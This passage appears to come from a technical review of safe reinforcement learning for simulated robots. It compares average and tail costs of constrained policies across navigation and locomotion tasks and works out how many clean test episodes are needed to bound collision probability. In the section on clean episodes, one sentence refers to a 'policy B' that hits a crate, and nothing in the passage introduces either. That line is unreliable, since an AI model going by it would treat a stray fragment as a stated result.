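| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
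| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

The tail cost ranges from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, but most of these policies also exceed the limit on average, which is a more basic problem. The three PointGoal1 policies with returns above 25 have about twice the permitted average cost. Even without the worst tenth of their episodes, their average cost is 40 or more, so a typical episode exceeds the limit.

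In the table, only CPO on PointGoal1 meets the average cost limit and still has a bad tail. The worst tenth of its episodes accounts for nearly three quarters of its total cost. It also reached few goals, with a return of 2.9. The table's evidence that policies can be safe on average but unsafe in the tail therefore comes from three runs of one algorithm.

An algorithm can meet the average limit of 25 and still have a tail above 25. Since costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes must average between one and ten times the overall average. A policy that averages exactly 25 is therefore tail-safe only if every episode costs the same. A policy with a tail above 250, as in three of the rows, must have exceeded the average limit.

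Short training may explain part of the excess. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained TRPO-Lag on PointGoal1 for ten million steps, also with a limit of 25, and tested the policy on 10,000 episodes. Its average return was 21.7 and its average cost was 29.3, much closer to the limit than the 47 that Tetteh and Fleming measured. This was a single training run, so the difference could also be due to luck or tuning.

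In the larger test, just under half of the episodes had a cost above 25, and 2.1% had a cost above 100. With unconstrained TRPO, 12.3% had a cost above 100, so the cost limit made these episodes rarer.

GS and colleagues then added random errors to the robot's sensor readings, scaled to 5% of each reading's range. With one type of noise, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 rose from 2.1% to 8.2%, and the return dropped to 3.6. The average cost fell from 29.3 to 26.1, so someone looking only at the average would have concluded that worse sensors made the robot slightly safer.

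### Stricter constraints lose the reward first

If a limit on the average leaves a bad tail, the natural response is to constrain the tail. Tetteh and Fleming tried this in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, using four families of methods:

- Thirteen runs estimated from which states the robot could still stay safe, and put safety first in the others.
- Four gave the policy its remaining cost budget, as Sootla and colleagues do.
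- Twelve adjusted a Lagrange multiplier according to the tail of recent episodes instead of their average.
- Nine predicted the whole distribution of future costs for each action and penalized its upper end.

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return approached zero, but the tail stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every setting, and the tail was between 200 and 420.

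This result is strange because a robot that never moves would do better. *SafeDreamer* (2023) notes that robots in these tasks start in a safe region, and the hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a parked robot has a cost of 0 and a return of about 0. Tail-safe policies therefore exist, but these methods lost the reward without producing one.

Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time for several navigation policies, and in the worst episodes it built up over long stretches. The robots may have been getting stuck in hazards. The hazards are flat circles that don't push a robot out, so a policy that has learned to move very little could drift into one and stay there.

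The training signal was also poor in some of the runs. The methods that adjusted a multiplier based on the tail of the cost distribution used the ten most recent episodes, so the worst tenth was a single episode, and one unlucky layout could raise the penalty for every state. The 38 runs used one random seed per setting, so they are better evidence of a common pattern than of how any particular method performs.

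### Tail control in speed-limited robots

The results were very different for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. For these, Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, which they adapted from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. It penalizes the highest quarter of the predicted costs and, while collecting data, favors actions that might have a high reward and a low cost. Each cell below gives the return, then the tail.

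| Robot | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lag | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run for the first three robots and in four of five runs for Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a tail of 28.3. SAC-Lag was tail-safe in every run for Ant and Walker2d, and it earned more reward than OQ-SAC with Ant.

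OQ-SAC's special features don't seem to explain why its policies were tail-safe. A variant that penalized the average predicted cost was also tail-safe in every run for HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two robots it was tested on, and so was a variant without the optimistic exploration. Training with a lower limit also worked in some cases. With a limit of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lag produced a tail-safe HalfCheetah policy with a return of 1,693. With a limit of 5, PPO-Lag produced a tail-safe Hopper policy with a return of 1,319. Each of these two results comes from one run.

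On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the two Lagrangian methods controlled the tail. Average returns never exceeded 8, and tail costs ranged from 76 to 475. In PointPush1, where the robot must push a box to a goal, OQ-SAC had an average cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204, so nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. This is a second example of a policy that meets the limit on average cost but has a bad tail, and it also earned almost no return.

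The tests by GS and colleagues show a similar contrast. Their TRPO-Lag policy for Ant, which has a speed limit, had an average cost of 29.8, about the same as in PointGoal1, but none of its 10,000 episodes had a cost above 100. A speed limit doesn't guarantee this result, though, as 80% of Ant's episodes with PPO-Lag had a cost above 100.

### Why navigation is harder

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe (a cost of at most 25) and rewarding. In 200 test episodes each, OQ-SAC's policies were safe 100% of the time with HalfCheetah and 99.5% with Walker2d, and the typical safe episode had a return above 2,900. In PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no reward. Some safe episodes in PointButton1 earned high rewards, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

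Part of this explanation is true by definition. If the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, then at least 91 of the 100 cost at most 25. Any tail-safe policy with a high return must therefore produce safe, rewarding episodes most of the time. This doesn't explain why training produced such policies for robots that run but not for robots that navigate.

To look into this, they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number.

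| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return of safe episodes | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one, four and eight hazards, the return hardly changes, while safe episodes become rarer and the tail grows, which fits the explanation. But even with a single hazard, where 90% of episodes are safe and rewarding, the policy isn't tail-safe. The run with two hazards doesn't fit the trend. The robot earned no reward, yet its six unsafe episodes must have averaged at least 177 unsafe steps. Because each row reports only one run, a failed run can look like an effect of the hazard count.

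The penalty in this experiment was also fairly weak. OQ-SAC uses a fixed penalty weight that the designer chooses for each task. In the run with eight hazards, one unit of predicted cost outweighed about two steps of average reward, compared with about nine for HalfCheetah. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a stronger penalty could achieve with one or four hazards.

There is also evidence that safe, rewarding policies exist for navigation tasks. *SafeDreamer* describes an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. In PointGoal1 and PointPush1, the algorithm reportedly had nearly zero cost and earned as much reward as a similar algorithm without constraints. A policy's tail cost can't exceed ten times its average cost, so any policy with an average below 2.5 is tail-safe. If the result holds up, safe, rewarding episodes are scarce because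 of the algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested, not because of the tasks.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports less favourable results for the same algorithm. It confirms the very low cost but reports a significant loss of reward, and the algorithm failed to learn at all in two tasks with legged robots.

In the 2025 paper's test with PPO-Lag, navigation policies trained with an average cost limit of 2 were less safe and earned less reward than those trained with a limit of 25. The factor of ten suggests that a limit of 2.5 or less would be sufficient if the algorithms could meet it. Lower limits helped the running robots, so the difficulty seems to lie in what these algorithms can learn in navigation tasks.

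One plausible reason is that a running robot can correct its speed at any moment, and its surroundings are the same in every episode. A navigating robot faces a new layout each time, and in some layouts hazards may lie across the direct route to the goal. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they can't separate such factors, because they controlled the tail in all of the running and walking tasks and none of the navigation tasks.

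### How many clean episodes are enough?

These figures measure cost, not the probability of a collision. In PointGoal1, cost comes only from time spent inside the hazard circles, so CPO's tail of 139 means 139 steps inside them and no crashes. Conversely, policy B would easily count as tail-safe even though it hits the crate on every trip.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) ends each PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 episode at its first violation and reports the share of episodes that fail. Entering a hazard zone counts as a failure.

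Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent test episodes without a collision. If its true collision probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The best result in the study by Tetteh and Fleming was for OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah policies, which had no unsafe steps in 100 test episodes each. Each policy could still have a violation probability of just under 3%.

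| Collision probability to rule out | Clean episodes needed | Time for ten-second trips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 83 hours |

*ProbTest* (2025) applies the same calculation to software tests and runs trained policies 299 or 2,995 times, depending on the property being tested. In its experiments, the tests caught a violation at least 99% of the time when the policy's failure probability was above the chosen threshold.

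A few failures considerably increase the number of test episodes needed. GS and colleagues calculate that, to show with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time, a tester needs 45 episodes if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 306 if there are ten and 1,202 if there are 50. A policy whose true failure rate is only slightly below 5% therefore needs a very long test.

The tester also has to fix the number of episodes in advance. Someone who adds episodes after each failure until the policy passes will approve unsafe policies more often than the stated confidence suggests. Choosing among many policies causes a similar problem. A robot policy that causes a collision in 3% of episodes has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 episodes without one, but if a designer trains 20 such policies, the chance that at least one of them does so is 62%. The designer should therefore test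 the chosen policy again on new episodes.
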